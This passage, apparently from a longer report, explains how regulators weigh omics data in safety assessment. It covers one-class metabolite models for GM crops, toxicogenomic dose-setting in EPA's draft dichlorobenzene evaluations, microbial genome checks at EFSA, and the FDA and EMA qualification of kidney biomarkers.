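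The number of proteins that differed ranged from 2 in one plot to 70 in another, but only 2 differed when the researchers combined all the plots. All the metabolites were within their tolerance intervals, but six Intacta proteins (two from one plot and four from another) fell outside theirs. The laboratory had not detected any of the six in the conventional varieties. The researchers concluded that Intacta was not equivalent under EFSA's rules.

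However, ten proteins from the non-GM counterpart were also outside the intervals, compared with six from the GM soybean. The researchers took this as a sign that EFSA's test doesn't work for such data. They may be right, but it also means that nobody can attribute the six GM results to the modification. The intervals were based on only 20 observations, which is very few for estimating where the most extreme 1% of values begins. The researchers also measured proteins in the leaves, not in the beans that people eat.

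The same researchers ran a second analysis on the plot they thought had the least environmental variation. They found 78 altered proteins, 43 of which resembled known allergens closely enough to meet a standard screening threshold of 35% identity. That threshold comes from guidelines for new proteins, and soybeans, a common cause of food allergy, naturally contain many proteins that resemble allergens. A reader can't conclude much from the 43 without knowing how many of the plot's other 5,600 or so proteins would also meet the threshold.

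### The one-class model

In 2014, van Dijk and colleagues proposed judging the whole profile at once instead of testing thousands of substances one at a time. They used a one-class model, so called because it describes one group (varieties accepted as safe) and asks only whether a new variety belongs to it. They don't need examples of harmful varieties to build it, which is convenient because there are hardly any. The procedure is roughly this:

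1. Choose conventional varieties with a history of safe use, and measure the same set of metabolites or genes in each.
2. Calculate the average profile, how much each substance varies, and which substances tend to rise and fall together.
3. Set a limit on the distance from the average, so that only a small share of safe varieties (usually 5%) should exceed it.
4. Measure the new variety and flag it for further study if its distance is over the limit.

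A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations a profile is from the average while allowing for correlations. If **x** is the new profile, **m** the average profile and **S** the covariance matrix (a table of how the substances vary, alone and together), the squared distance is

D² = (**x** − **m**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **m**).

Suppose two metabolites have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary potatoes, so they usually rise and fall together. A potato in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7. A substance-by-substance test would pass this potato because each value is normal by itself, but the combination is very unusual.

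The distance can't be calculated when there are more substances than varieties, which is nearly always the case in omics. The data then contain no variation in some directions, so **S** has no inverse. *Improved One-Class Modeling of High-Dimensional Metabolomics Data via Eigenvalue-Shrinkage* (Brini, Avagyan and colleagues, 2021) solves this by blending **S** with a simpler matrix that treats the substances as uncorrelated. The weight on the simpler matrix can range from 0 to 1, and the best value for the paper's potato data was about 0.6, so the model's definition of normal depended more on a simplifying assumption than on the potato data.

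They measured 458 metabolites in 62 samples of potato tubers. They trained the model on 41 conventional varieties, all grown at Wageningen in the Netherlands. When they left out each variety in turn and tested it against the rest, the model wrongly flagged 6 of the 41, or about 15%, three times the intended rate. With so few varieties, the true rate could be from about 6% to 29%.

They then tried the model on the other 21 samples:

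| Samples | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM potatoes with resistance genes from crossable species, same site | 8 | 1 |
| Conventional starch potatoes, same site | 3 | 3 |
| Conventional eating potatoes with a history of safe use, other sites | 10 | 10 |

Brini and colleagues read the first row as an early sign that this kind of modification does not disturb the tuber's overall composition. That seems reasonable. The last row is more of a problem for regulatory use, because a regulator wants to know whether a potato is safe wherever it grew, and the model flagged every safe potato grown outside Wageningen. The researchers explain that the model had only learned what potatoes from Wageningen look like, and in that sense it worked correctly.

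One solution is to train the model on potatoes from many sites and seasons. It would then stop flagging potatoes because of the soil they grew in, but the normal range would also get wider, so a GM potato with a real problem could more easily fall within it. Bedair and Glenn note that a model built separately for each study, from varieties grown alongside the GM crop, captures only a snapshot of natural variation. They add that if regulators instead add data to one model over many years, laboratories have to keep using the same methods and can't adopt better instruments.

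### Would profiling add anything?

Bedair and Glenn think profiling has not yet improved a safety assessment, and some evidence supports them. Researchers applied a one-class model to MON 810, an insect-resistant GM maize, and found that it differed from its counterparts no more than conventional varieties differ from each other. The fixed list had already led to the same conclusion. They also argue that the list has a good record. Between 1992 and 2017, 40 countries (counting the EU as one) granted 1,995 food approvals for GM crops, and Bedair and Glenn know of no approved crop that has harmed anyone.

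Profiling also faces serious technical objections. A single plant species may make tens of thousands of metabolites, and no single method extracts and detects them all. Most profiling studies cannot identify more than half of the signals they record, even tentatively. Laboratories use different instruments and procedures, so one laboratory's normal range may not apply to another's data. Profiling misses some components on the OECD list, such as fibre and minerals, so it could not replace all the existing tests.

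Critics answer that these arguments protect a narrow test. If half the signals are unidentified, that is also a reason to doubt that a list of known substances covers everything important. The safety record is less informative than it sounds, because farmers and doctors would notice a strong poison but probably not a small rise in a common disease. Bedair and Glenn mention that US farmers raised more than 95 billion chickens between 2000 and 2011, almost entirely on GM feed. But meat chickens live only for weeks, so they could not show a harm that takes years to appear.

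Neither side can show how well profiling detects a dangerous crop, because almost every crop that researchers have profiled appears to be safe. These researchers can estimate how often profiling raises a false alarm, but not its sensitivity. If profiling and the fixed list agree on a harmless maize, that doesn't show whether they would agree on a harmful one. The developers of new skin allergy tests had the opposite problem, with plenty of sensitisers but too few harmless chemicals.

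The best substitute is probably to test the model on another kind of sample. Brini and colleagues also trained their model on urine from 120 healthy people. It then flagged all 18 patients who had one of seven inherited metabolic diseases, so a one-class model can find abnormalities that were absent from its training data. The model also flagged 10 of 17 healthy people whose urine was unusual because of their diet, so a flag alone doesn't show that someone is ill.

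In 2017, Christ and colleagues used untargeted profiling on plants with a gene called BAR, which protects them from the weedkiller glufosinate. BAR works by attaching a small chemical group to the weedkiller, and the study found that it does the same to two of the plants' own amino acids. Tests that measure a fixed list of substances tend to miss side reactions like this. But Bedair and Glenn note that GM soybeans contained only about 0.25 nanomoles per gram of one of the altered substances, compared with 0.1 in ordinary soybeans. The unaltered amino acid is about ten thousand times more abundant. Regulators had approved such crops for years, and nobody has shown that the trace amounts are harmful.

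A difference between a GM crop and its non-GM counterpart does not by itself show a hazard. To show one, someone has to establish that the difference appears in repeated trials, that the modification caused it rather than the weather, and that people would eat enough of the substance to be harmed. In 2016, Mesnage and colleagues claimed that the GM maize NK603 was not equivalent to its counterpart, but their evidence fell short at an early step. Reviewers, including EFSA staff, objected that the researchers had not replicated their grain samples, had not shown how closely the two maize lines were related, and had no data on natural variation.

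Profiling could still be useful for telling assessors where to look. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful crops are. Suppose one GM variety in 1,000 contained a new toxin, and a one-class model flagged every such variety. At the false alarm rate from the potato study, it would also flag about 146 of the 999 harmless ones, so less than 1% of flags would be correct. That could be acceptable if checking a flag only means identifying a few metabolites, but companies will reasonably object if it means another year of field trials.

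Kok and colleagues, who developed the potato model further, suggested a compromise in which only GM varieties that differ on the existing list would go through profiling. This would save money and might allow regulators to drop some animal feeding trials. It would not satisfy the critics, since a variety with an unexpected toxin but normal nutrients would never be profiled.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Bedair and Glenn work for Bayer, which sells GM seed and would have to pay for extra tests. Clarke's co-authors came from Syngenta, which supplied the GM soybean, and Metabolon, which sells metabolic profiling. This may help explain why they recommend profiling in safety assessments and also found no problem with the soybean. The researchers who ran the Brazilian trial were promoting their own method of analysing omics data. Because these interests differ, the studies'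 designs are more useful to examine than their funding.

### Why the rules have not changed

EFSA put the question to outside experts in Berlin in April 2018. Starting from the one-class model, one of four discussion groups considered whether metabolomics could add to or replace the existing comparison of GM plants. Aguilera, Aguilera-Gomez and colleagues report in *Outcomes from EFSA’s Scientific Colloquium on omics in risk assessment* that the group thought it could do either, depending on the case. The group saw advantages in measuring more compounds and looking at whole metabolic pathways, and thought the approach might save money if regulators accepted it worldwide. But laboratories would first need standard protocols and statistics, and regulators would need a common way to interpret the results.

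This was more favourable to profiling than Bedair and Glenn were two years later, but it did not commit EFSA to anything. EFSA describes its colloquia as opportunities for debate and "not consensus meetings". In the final report, *EFSA Scientific Colloquium 24*, Aguilera, Aguilera-Gomez and colleagues (2018) called omics a valuable addition to some kinds of risk assessment, but said regulators would need a consistent framework for reporting the data before they could use it routinely. Food Packaging Forum's *Use of omics in risk assessment* (2018) also listed the difficulty of linking omics results to visible effects in the organism as one of the main obstacles. EFSA has since obtained a roadmap that proposes six projects to widen the use of omics across all its fields.

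In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took a similar view in their 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops*. They thought omics methods could help detect unintended changes in new crops. Bedair and Glenn cite the same report for the good safety record of the crops already on the market. Together, these points explain fairly well why regulators have not rushed to require omics profiling. The current test has a plausible gap, but there is no known case of that gap harming anyone.

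Research that might close the gap has been secondary to other work. In G-TwYST, an EU-funded project that fed GM maize to rats for up to two years, researchers profiled a limited number of samples from the maize harvests. *G-TwYST harmonisation of statistical methods for use of omics data* describes untargeted profiling as potentially an excellent check for unintended effects, and notes that such plant material is easy to obtain. Building a reference set that covers many varieties, sites and seasons would take much more than the material left over from a feeding trial, and no single company has much reason to pay for it.

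EFSA already receives one kind of omics data on GM plants. Companies include DNA sequences in their applications, and in 2018 EFSA published a technical note on the quality it expects. Regulators have probably accepted sequencing more readily because it answers a narrow question that assessors were already asking, namely what DNA the company inserted and where it ended up. Assessors have no such question for a metabolic profile to answer, and until regulators agree on what they would do about an unusual profile, they have little reason to require one.

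## How far have omics data got in assessing chemicals and microbes?

Toxicologists who assess industrial chemicals have more use for gene data than EFSA's crop experts do. The toxicologists already ask how a chemical causes harm and what dose is low enough to be safe, and changes in gene activity could help answer both questions. They also have far more chemicals to assess than anyone can afford to test in the usual way.

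Toxicologists began measuring gene activity on a large scale around 2000, using microarrays, which are small slides carrying probes for thousands of genes. The new field was called toxicogenomics. More than twenty years later, US regulators have proposed using gene activity data to help set a safe level for an industrial chemical, but the proposal is still a draft.

### A chain from gene to disease

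In December 2003, the European and US bodies that validate alternatives to animal tests held a workshop in Ispra, Italy, on what it would take to validate toxicogenomics. Corvi, Ahr and colleagues (2005), in *Meeting Report*, illustrate the problem with a chemical that harms the liver:

1. A microarray produces a set of readings.
2. The readings indicate that a cluster of related genes has become more active.
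3. Those genes increase the production of a liver enzyme, which turns the chemical into something toxic.
4. The liver develops a lesion that a pathologist can see.
5. Lesions of this kind have a known link to cancer in people.

Each move from one line to the next is a prediction, and regulators want evidence for all four. If each prediction were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. A pathologist who finds the lesion in an ordinary feeding study starts at line 4 and needs only one prediction, which helps explain why regulators trust lesions more than gene data.

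Because the chain is divided into links, a laboratory that buys a better instrument has to check the readings again, but the evidence that the enzyme causes the lesion still stands. Corvi and colleagues call this a modular approach to validation. They were right to worry that a rigid procedure would freeze a technology that was still improving. RNA sequencing has since largely replaced microarrays, so a committee that had spent ten years validating one model of microarray would have approved an obsolete product.

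The workshop also discussed which gene measurements to validate first. A laboratory can look for a biomarker, which is one gene or a small set whose activity marks a known type of injury. It can also train a computer model to classify new chemicals by a signature, which is a pattern across ten to several hundred genes. Corvi and colleagues preferred biomarkers in the short term, because toxicologists are used to them and can confirm them with another technique. Signature models need a large set of well-studied chemicals for training. In 2005 the companies selling these models had not released the underlying data or algorithms, so regulators could not check the models.

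Participants thought gene data could soon help explain how a chemical works or decide which chemicals to test first. They saw estimating a safe dose from gene data alone as a much longer-term goal. At the time, US agencies would not base a decision on genomic data alone, but they encouraged companies to submit it voluntarily.

### Do laboratories get the same readings?

The link between readings and gene activity is the easiest to test because it requires no knowledge of toxicity. The MicroArray Quality Control project, led by FDA scientists, tested it on a large scale and published its results in 2006. Laboratories using several manufacturers' microarrays measured the same samples of human RNA, the molecule that cells copy from a gene when it is active. One sample came from a blend of cell lines and another from human brain. The project also mixed the two in proportions of 3:1 and 1:3, so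 readings for a gene that was more active in the brain should have risen steadily with the share of brain RNA. Laboratories using the same brand agreed on roughly nine-tenths of the genes that differed between the samples, and those using different brands agreed on about three-quarters.

This did much to answer critics who suspected that microarray results were mostly noise. But brain tissue and cultured cells differ in the activity of thousands of genes, often by a lot, whereas a low dose of a chemical may change the activity of a few genes slightly. Sending every laboratory the same RNA also removed the natural variation between animals. A companion study of rats given plant toxins also found good agreement, which partly meets these objections, but it could not show what the changes meant for the rats' health.

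In the project's second phase, published in 2010, 36 teams used the same six data sets to build more than 30,000 models predicting 13 outcomes, including liver and lung damage in rodents and the course of cancer in patients. The models' performance depended largely on the outcome being predicted and the team's skill, while different statistical methods often did about equally well. The influence of skill is awkward for regulators, who need any competent laboratory to get the same result.

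Newer instruments haven't removed the differences. *Applying genomics in regulatory toxicology* (Gant, Auerbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison in which Li and colleagues measured identical samples with microarrays, RNA sequencing and a targeted sequencing method called TempO-Seq. They processed all the data to the same standard, so the processing could not explain any disagreement. RNA sequencing detected the largest number of changed genes and microarrays the smallest, and many genes were detected by only one method. The experiment had just three replicates per treatment, so many genes were probably close enough to the threshold for counting as changed that they could have fallen on either side.

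### Many ways to process the same data

Gant and colleagues reported on a workshop held by ECETOC, a scientific body that chemical companies fund. ECETOC's work on this problem grew out of a study of rats exposed to chemicals that block male hormones. The study produced 120 microarrays. When processing them, the researchers realised that no internationally accepted method existed for turning the raw readings into a list of changed genes. One of the three sets of readings also differed visibly from the others for purely technical reasons.

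An analyst must decide, among other things, which faulty samples to discard, how to correct for differences between batches, and how big a change must be to count. In an invented example, one analyst counts any gene whose activity has risen by half and reports 400 changed genes, while another requires a doubling and reports 90. Both rules are defensible, but the second makes the chemical look safer.

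ECETOC workshops in 2015 and 2016 eventually led to two tools. One is the Omics Data Analysis Framework, a fixed series of steps, with public code, for turning raw readings into a list of changed genes. Its developers offer it as a common reference point but don't insist that everyone use it. An analyst who prefers another method can run both and show how much the answer changes.

The other is the OECD Omics Reporting Framework. ECETOC's proposal went to an OECD expert group in 2016, and the project joined the group's work plan in December 2017, led by the United States, Canada and the UK. The framework consists of reporting modules, including one in which the laboratory describes the experiment on the animals or cells. Others cover how it collected and processed the data, with a separate module for each technology, and how it did the statistical analysis. Once the modules are complete, a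 reviewer can repeat the company's analysis and try a different one to see whether the conclusion holds.

Gant and colleagues acknowledge that neither tool shows a reviewer what the changed genes mean. They hope the OECD will eventually turn this work into guidance and then into test guidelines, so that member countries would have to accept the data.

### When is a changed gene a sign of harm?

The liver makes extra enzymes when exposed to an unfamiliar chemical. This can be an adaptive change, in which the body copes and returns to normal when exposure stops. At a higher dose or after longer exposure, the same response may become part of an adverse change that damages the liver. Corvi and colleagues warned that gene or protein changes alone are not enough to distinguish adaptive changes from adverse ones.

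The usual solution is phenotypic anchoring, or matching changes in gene activity to damage that a pathologist can see. If a group of genes becomes active in every rat with liver damage and in no healthy rat, those genes are probably connected with the damage. But Gant and colleagues point out that once a pathologist has found damage, a regulator usually needs no further evidence. Gene data would be most useful when the liver looks normal, but then the study has no visible damage to anchor them to.

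Companies have another reason to hold back. A standard feeding study produces a manageable number of results, but an omics study can produce thousands. Unless regulators agree beforehand which ones matter, the company could in theory have to explain them all, so a careful company might decide it is safer not to run the study.

Researchers can set thresholds for a single well-studied pathway if they have enough data. Frank Sistare, a toxicologist who had worked in drug development, told the ECETOC workshop about genes that respond when a chemical activates the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein in liver cells that is involved in some rodent tumours. Using data on 713 drug candidates, he and his colleagues set thresholds of a sevenfold increase for one gene and a 1.8-fold increase for another. They set further thresholds for substances of lower and higher tumour concern. Very few organisations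 have data on 713 compounds for one receptor, so setting such thresholds for every pathway would take a long time.

Gant and colleagues call it "disappointing" that regulators still don't routinely use omics data after more than twenty years of research. Companies use the methods internally to choose between candidate products, and they sometimes submit gene data to support their explanation of how a chemical works. Gant and colleagues think the remaining obstacles are mainly in interpreting the data, rather than in producing or processing them. Several of them work for pesticide companies, which would benefit from shorter tests, but others work for the EPA, the FDA and the European Chemicals Agency, so the complaint doesn't come only from industry.

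### Calculating a safe dose without explaining every gene

If interpretation is the main obstacle, regulators could use gene data in ways that require less interpretation. One such use is to find a transcriptomic point of departure, a dose at which coordinated changes in gene activity begin. Regulators can calculate a safe exposure from this dose, just as they would from the dose that first damages an organ.

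There are several ways to do the calculation. The example below uses invented numbers and follows a definition in EPA's *Draft Transcriptomic Assessment for o-Dichlorobenzene and p-Dichlorobenzene* (2026). A laboratory gives groups of rats a chemical daily for five days, at doses from 1 to 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and then measures gene activity in their livers.

The analyst fits a dose-response curve to each gene. For example, a gene's activity might average 100 units in the untreated rats, with a standard deviation of 10. If the analyst counts a shift of one standard deviation as a response, the threshold is 110 units. If activity rises by 1.1 units for each extra mg/kg, the curve crosses that threshold at about 9 mg/kg, which is the gene's benchmark dose. The analyst excludes genes that show no reliable trend.

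The analyst then groups the remaining genes into pathways, using a public database that lists which genes take part in which biological process, and finds the median benchmark dose in each:

| Pathway | Benchmark doses of its genes (mg/kg per day) | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fat metabolism | 4, 6, 9, 15, 40 | 9 |
| Response to oxidative stress | 12, 18, 20, 35 | 19 |
| Cell division | 30, 45, 80 | 45 |
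| Immune signalling | 2, 70 | none (fewer than three genes) |

The lowest median is 9 mg/kg, for fat metabolism. Because the curves are uncertain, the analyst uses the lower confidence limit, 6 mg/kg, as the point of departure. In this example, regulators divide it by three uncertainty factors of 10: one because people may be more sensitive than rats, one because some people are more sensitive than others, and one because nobody has done longer studies. The result is 0.006 mg/kg per day, or about 0.36 mg a day for a 60 kg person.

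The analyst never had to decide whether a change in fat metabolism harms the liver, because the claim is only that no pathway shows a coordinated change below 6 mg/kg, so harm is unlikely below that dose. The method also tolerates some errors. The gene that responded at 2 mg/kg didn't affect the answer, because its pathway contained too few responding genes. If the analyst had missed the fat metabolism pathway, the lowest median would have been 19 instead of 9, a small difference compared with a combined uncertainty factor of 1,000.

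Real data partly support this. Gant and colleagues describe an analysis, presented by the toxicologist Carole Yauk, that applied 11 ways of choosing gene sets to six chemicals. Most of the resulting points of departure were within a factor of three of those based on visible harms, and all were within a factor of ten. Microarrays, RNA sequencing and a simpler laboratory technique also gave similar points of departure. So two laboratories can disagree about many individual genes and still arrive at roughly the same dose. But six chemicals are too few to show how often the method fails badly.

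Noise is a bigger problem when the analyst searches thousands of pathways and keeps the lowest value, because some pathways will appear to respond early by chance. One remedy is to run the whole analysis on data with no real effect and count how many pathways still appear. Scott Auerbach, of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), told the workshop that he had done this when using gene data to assess chemicals that contaminated the Elk River.

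Workshop participants disagreed about whether such a dose needs a biological explanation. Some wanted a plausible link between the responding pathway and a known harm, and wanted to know whether the body could recover from the change. Others thought regulators could protect people by keeping exposure below the level at which coordinated changes begin, whatever those changes mean. The second view is reasonable if the only question is how much exposure to allow, but it will make some limits stricter than necessary because they will be based on harmless changes. It also doesn't help an official decide whether to label a chemical as a carcinogen, because the calculation produces a dose but doesn't show whether the chemical causes cancer.

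### The EPA's five-day studies

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has gone furthest with this idea. The EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP) is a standard procedure for chemicals with little safety data. It combines a short animal study with fixed rules for the analysis and uses the lowest pathway median, much as in the example above. The result is a reference value, which EPA defines as a daily oral dose likely to be without appreciable risk over long-term exposure. An expert panel discussed the method in July 2023, and EPA published the first ETAP on a chemical in March 2024.

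The justification for inferring the effects of a lifetime's exposure from five days of exposure is empirical. EPA plotted transcriptomic benchmark doses from short studies in rats and mice against the lowest benchmark doses for visible harm, including cancer, from two-year studies of the same chemicals. The agency describes the agreement as high, and its plots mark a tenfold difference in either direction for comparison.

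A tenfold difference between gene data and the two-year study matters more when the gene data give the higher dose. If the gene data give 9 mg/kg and the study gives 0.9, regulators will set the limit ten times too high, and the error will use up one of the tenfold uncertainty factors they included for another purpose. If the study gives 90, the limit will be stricter than it needs to be.

The comparison also includes only chemicals that had both a transcriptomic value and a value from a two-year study. It would leave out a chemical that changed gene activity but caused no harm in two years, or one that caused tumours without a measurable change in gene activity in the short study. The plots therefore show how well the doses match when both methods find an effect, but not how often one method finds an effect that the other misses. The pathway and the harm also sometimes came from different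 organs. That is acceptable for setting a limit, but it means the agreement is evidence about doses and not about what caused the harm.

In April 2026 the EPA proposed using gene data in a full risk evaluation of o-dichlorobenzene, an industrial solvent for waxes, resins and paints. At the EPA's request, NIEHS had exposed female rats and mice to the vapour for about six hours a day over five days. The rat study used ten untreated animals and five at each of six concentrations, from 1 to 500 parts per million. The total of 40 is half the number in a standard 90-day feeding study, and the mouse study was about the same size. A day after the last exposure, the researchers sampled the heart, kidney, liver, lung and ovary. Because the study used only females and sampled only those five organs, it could not detect an effect on the testes or the brain.

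The agency departed from its standard procedure. It searched a public database for gene sets whose names or descriptions mention any of five processes: inflammation, oxidative stress, toxicity to cells and two forms of cell death. It then ranked their benchmark doses (strictly, the lower confidence limits) and chose the 5th percentile for effects on the liver and lungs. If there were 200 gene sets, this rule would take roughly the tenth lowest value, while the standard procedure would take the lowest.

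EPA argues that the 5th percentile reflects sensitive responses without being overly sensitive, and it cites precedents, including its method for setting water quality criteria. The 5th percentile is steadier than the minimum, which can depend on one odd gene set, but it can never be lower than the minimum of the same list, so it will usually allow more exposure. The water precedent is only loosely comparable, because its percentile refers to differences in sensitivity between kinds of aquatic life, whereas database editors define the gene sets, which often share genes. If the editors split one slow-responding process into twenty overlapping sets, the 5th percentile could move although nothing had changed in the animals. Choosing gene sets by their connection with known harms also brings back some of the interpretation that the simpler method avoids.

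EPA's *o-Dichlorobenzene Draft Human and Environmental Hazard Assessment* (2026) uses transcriptomic values as "co-critical" points of departure, alongside conventional ones. The key inhalation studies include a two-generation reproduction study from 1989 and a 90-day mouse study from 2023 that followed an OECD guideline, but the agency considered these data incomplete. It also ran the standard ETAP analysis and put the output in an appendix, so reviewers can see how much the choice of rule affected the results.

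Earlier studies had found that a closely related chemical, p-dichlorobenzene, causes liver tumours in mice but not in rats, and EPA used gene data to explain why. The proposed cause is a protein called the constitutive androstane receptor (CAR), which can stimulate liver cells to multiply. Regulators have previously judged that rodent liver tumours arising in this way are not relevant to people. In the five-day studies, the activity of the genes that CAR controls changed more in mice than in rats, which fits the difference in tumours. Based on this and other evidence, EPA concluded that p-dichlorobenzene is not likely to cause cancer in people.

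This argument follows the Ispra chain to a reassuring conclusion. The gene data support the link from the chemical to the receptor. But the conclusion about people depends on the last link, that tumours of this type aren't relevant to humans, and a study of rats and mice can't test that. The new data give someone who doubts the earlier judgement about CAR no reason to change their mind.

Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Use of Gene Test to Assess Chemicals Sparks Mixed Reaction* (2026) reports that chemical manufacturers praised the agency's approach, while environmental health groups criticised it for ignoring evidence of harm. Both reactions are understandable, because the same set of documents uses gene data to fill a gap for one chemical and to set aside evidence of tumours for the other. The agency is also under political pressure to move quickly. In January 2026 it renewed its commitment to phase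 out tests on mammals, and US chemicals law requires it to promote alternatives, provided they yield information that is at least as good.

An independent scientific committee reviewed the method at a public meeting on 8–12 June, according to EPA's *Peer Review for Evaluating HHCB, phthalic anhydride, o-DCB, and p-DCB* (2026). In August the agency released draft risk evaluations of o-dichlorobenzene and p-dichlorobenzene, with comments due by 9 October. National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft TSCA Risk Evaluations for oDCB and pDCB* (2026) reports the preliminary finding that o-dichlorobenzene contributes to unreasonable risk for workers in 14 uses and for consumers in one. The preliminary finding for p-dichlorobenzene is that it contributes to unreasonable risk for workers in seven uses and for consumers who breathe it in from air care products. The use of gene data has not led the agency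 to clear either chemical, though these findings alone don't show how much the gene data affected the result.

### Why microbial genomes were easier

Whole-genome sequencing of microbes has advanced much faster in food safety. Companies use bacteria and yeasts to make food enzymes, and they add some live microbes to animal feed. EFSA requires the microbe's complete DNA sequence for several kinds of dossier.

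Assessors use the sequence to confirm the microbe's species, to see what any genetic engineering changed, and to look for genes that produce toxins or make the microbe resistant to antibiotics. To find resistance genes, software compares the sequence with databases of known ones. EFSA asks companies to report a match if it is at least 80% identical to a known gene and covers at least 70% of that gene's length. Two laboratories that use the same databases and the same strain should therefore produce almost the same list of matches.

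A bacterium's genome stays nearly the same from morning to evening, while the activity of a rat's genes can change with the time of day, the animal's age and how the laboratory cares for it. Corvi and colleagues asked researchers to measure this kind of variation before interpreting any response to a chemical, a step that is rarely needed with a genome.

The chain of evidence is also shorter for microbes than for chemicals. Scientists have known for decades that particular genes make bacteria resistant to particular antibiotics, and a laboratory can test for resistance in a day or two by growing the strain with the antibiotic. There is no equally quick way to find out whether a change in a rat's fat metabolism will lead to liver disease.

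As with the DNA sequences of GM crops, assessors use the data to answer a question they were already asking, and here a company can easily act on a bad answer. If a strain carries a resistance gene that it could pass to other bacteria, the company can delete the gene or choose another strain. A company whose chemical produces a worrying gene profile has no comparable remedy. It may have to pay for a longer animal study or abandon the product, so it has less reason to want the data.

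If EFSA follows its roadmap and uses omics in other fields, the microbial example suggests starting with questions that assessors can already act on. Using gene data to set a dose, as the EPA does, is a better example of this than searching for anything unusual.

Sequencing can flag a toxin gene that a microbe never switches on, and it can miss one that resembles nothing in the databases. EFSA therefore still expects toxicity studies as well as the genome for species without a well-established record of safe use. The fixed list of substances for GM crops has a similar limit, since it can miss a harmful substance that isn't on it.

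## How does a drug regulator approve a new measurement tool?

An FDA review team can accept a new measurement as part of one company's drug application, or the agency can qualify it for use by every company. The first route is more common, according to *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Most of these measurements are biomarkers, which are measured signs of a biological process, an injury or a response to treatment.

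A company with one drug to develop usually prefers the first route, because it gets an answer on the drug's timetable and can keep its data private. But the next company that wants to use the biomarker has to make the case for it again. Qualification removes that repetition, but someone has to collect enough evidence to cover other companies' drugs, including some that don't exist yet.

### Data that did not count

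In the early 2000s, drug companies were running microarrays on rats and patients, but they had good reason not to show the FDA results they might have to explain. FDA reviewers needed to see such data to learn how to interpret it.

The FDA responded with guidance that separated the genomic data a company had to submit from the data it could volunteer. Three FDA officials described the draft in *Regulatory Acceptance of Toxicogenomics Data* (Frueh, Huang and Lesko, 2004) and acknowledged that critics had faulted regulators for a lack of guidance. Under the final version, issued in 2005, a company had to submit genomic data if it relied on them, for example to argue that a dose was safe. It could also volunteer exploratory data, which the FDA would not use in deciding on the drug.

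The scheme led to cooperation with Europe and then to formal qualification. In 2004 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (then EMEA, now EMA) set up a framework for voluntary submissions of exploratory data. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) credits that framework with laying the groundwork for the first joint review of biomarkers. A later review article, *Pitfalls and limitations in translation from biomarker discovery to clinical utility*, traces formal qualification partly to experience with exploratory submissions.

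But the scheme did not make gene profiles a routine part of drug decisions, as the complaints at the ECETOC workshop nearly twenty years later show. This is not surprising, because reviewers can learn to read data without using them in decisions, but they don't find out what happens when they rely on them. The first biomarkers to qualify were also much simpler than a gene profile.

### Seven proteins in rat urine

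Doctors usually check the kidneys by measuring two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea, which healthy kidneys remove. Kidneys have a lot of spare capacity, so both readings can stay normal until the damage is extensive. Some proteins show up in the urine sooner, because injured kidney cells release them or fail to reabsorb them.

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, in which drug companies pool their safety-test data, asked both agencies to accept seven such measurements. The FDA's *List of Qualified Biomarkers* lists them as albumin, β2-microglobulin, clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, total protein and trefoil factor-3. Occupational Health & Safety reported that this was the first time a group of companies had jointly developed new safety tests and presented them to the two agencies.

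The evidence came mainly from rats. Researchers gave them substances that damage the kidney, measured the proteins in their urine, and compared the readings with what pathologists saw in the kidney tissue. Toxicologists often score a marker in such studies by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage has a higher reading than a randomly chosen rat without it. If the rat with kidney damage has the higher reading in 90 out of 100 such pairs, the area is 0.9. A perfect marker scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

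The FDA sent its qualification letter on 14 April 2008. Its review team's full report, *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), is dated nine months later and treats the exercise as a pilot. According to the title page of EMA's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009), the European committee also adopted its conclusions in April 2008, took public comments until July and published the final version in January 2009.

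Both agencies approved the markers only for limited use. The FDA lists the seven markers as indicators of kidney injury in rats, and companies must use them together with the traditional indicators.

The agencies would have had much more trouble accepting a broader claim. At the end of a rat study, a pathologist can cut open the kidneys and check every urine reading against the tissue. Nobody can do that with human volunteers, so a claim about people would have lacked a good comparator. A wrong reading would also do little harm in a rat study, because the assessors would have creatinine, urea and the pathologist's findings as well and would not be relying on the new markers to clear a drug.

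A urine test is useful even when a pathologist will later examine the kidneys, because technicians can collect urine from a living rat every few days and see when the injury begins and whether it heals. The pathologist can examine each rat only once, after its death. If a protein tracks kidney damage in rats, researchers also have a reason to try it in people.

A second group, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), followed in 2010 with more rat data. According to EMA's *Qualification Opinion ILSI/HESI Submission of Novel Renal Biomarkers for Toxicity*, HESI chose compounds that damage particular parts of the nephron, the kidney's filtering unit, and varied the dose and length of treatment to produce different injuries in male rats of two strains. Microscopic examination was again the gold standard. HESI has since claimed, in *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute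 (HESI)*, that the markers are now routine in drug safety testing across the industry. Because HESI helped develop the markers, this claim needs independent confirmation.

The FDA did not accept a human version until 2018. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* lists the six urine markers (clusterin, cystatin C, KIM-1, NAG, NGAL and osteopontin) that the agency accepted for detecting kidney injury in healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. Only three of the six were among the original seven. Another public-private group led the work. According to *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis*, it combined the six markers into a single measure that responds earlier than the traditional markers and before the damage is irreversible.

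Healthy volunteers are the easiest people to start with. If their readings rise after they take a drug, the drug is the likely cause, whereas a patient's readings might rise because of diabetes or an infection. The 2018 decision does not cover later trials, which involve patients. In May 2026, 18 years after the decision on rats, the FDA asked companies for any human data they could share on the same six markers, as AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* reports.

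### Eleven biomarkers in nineteen years

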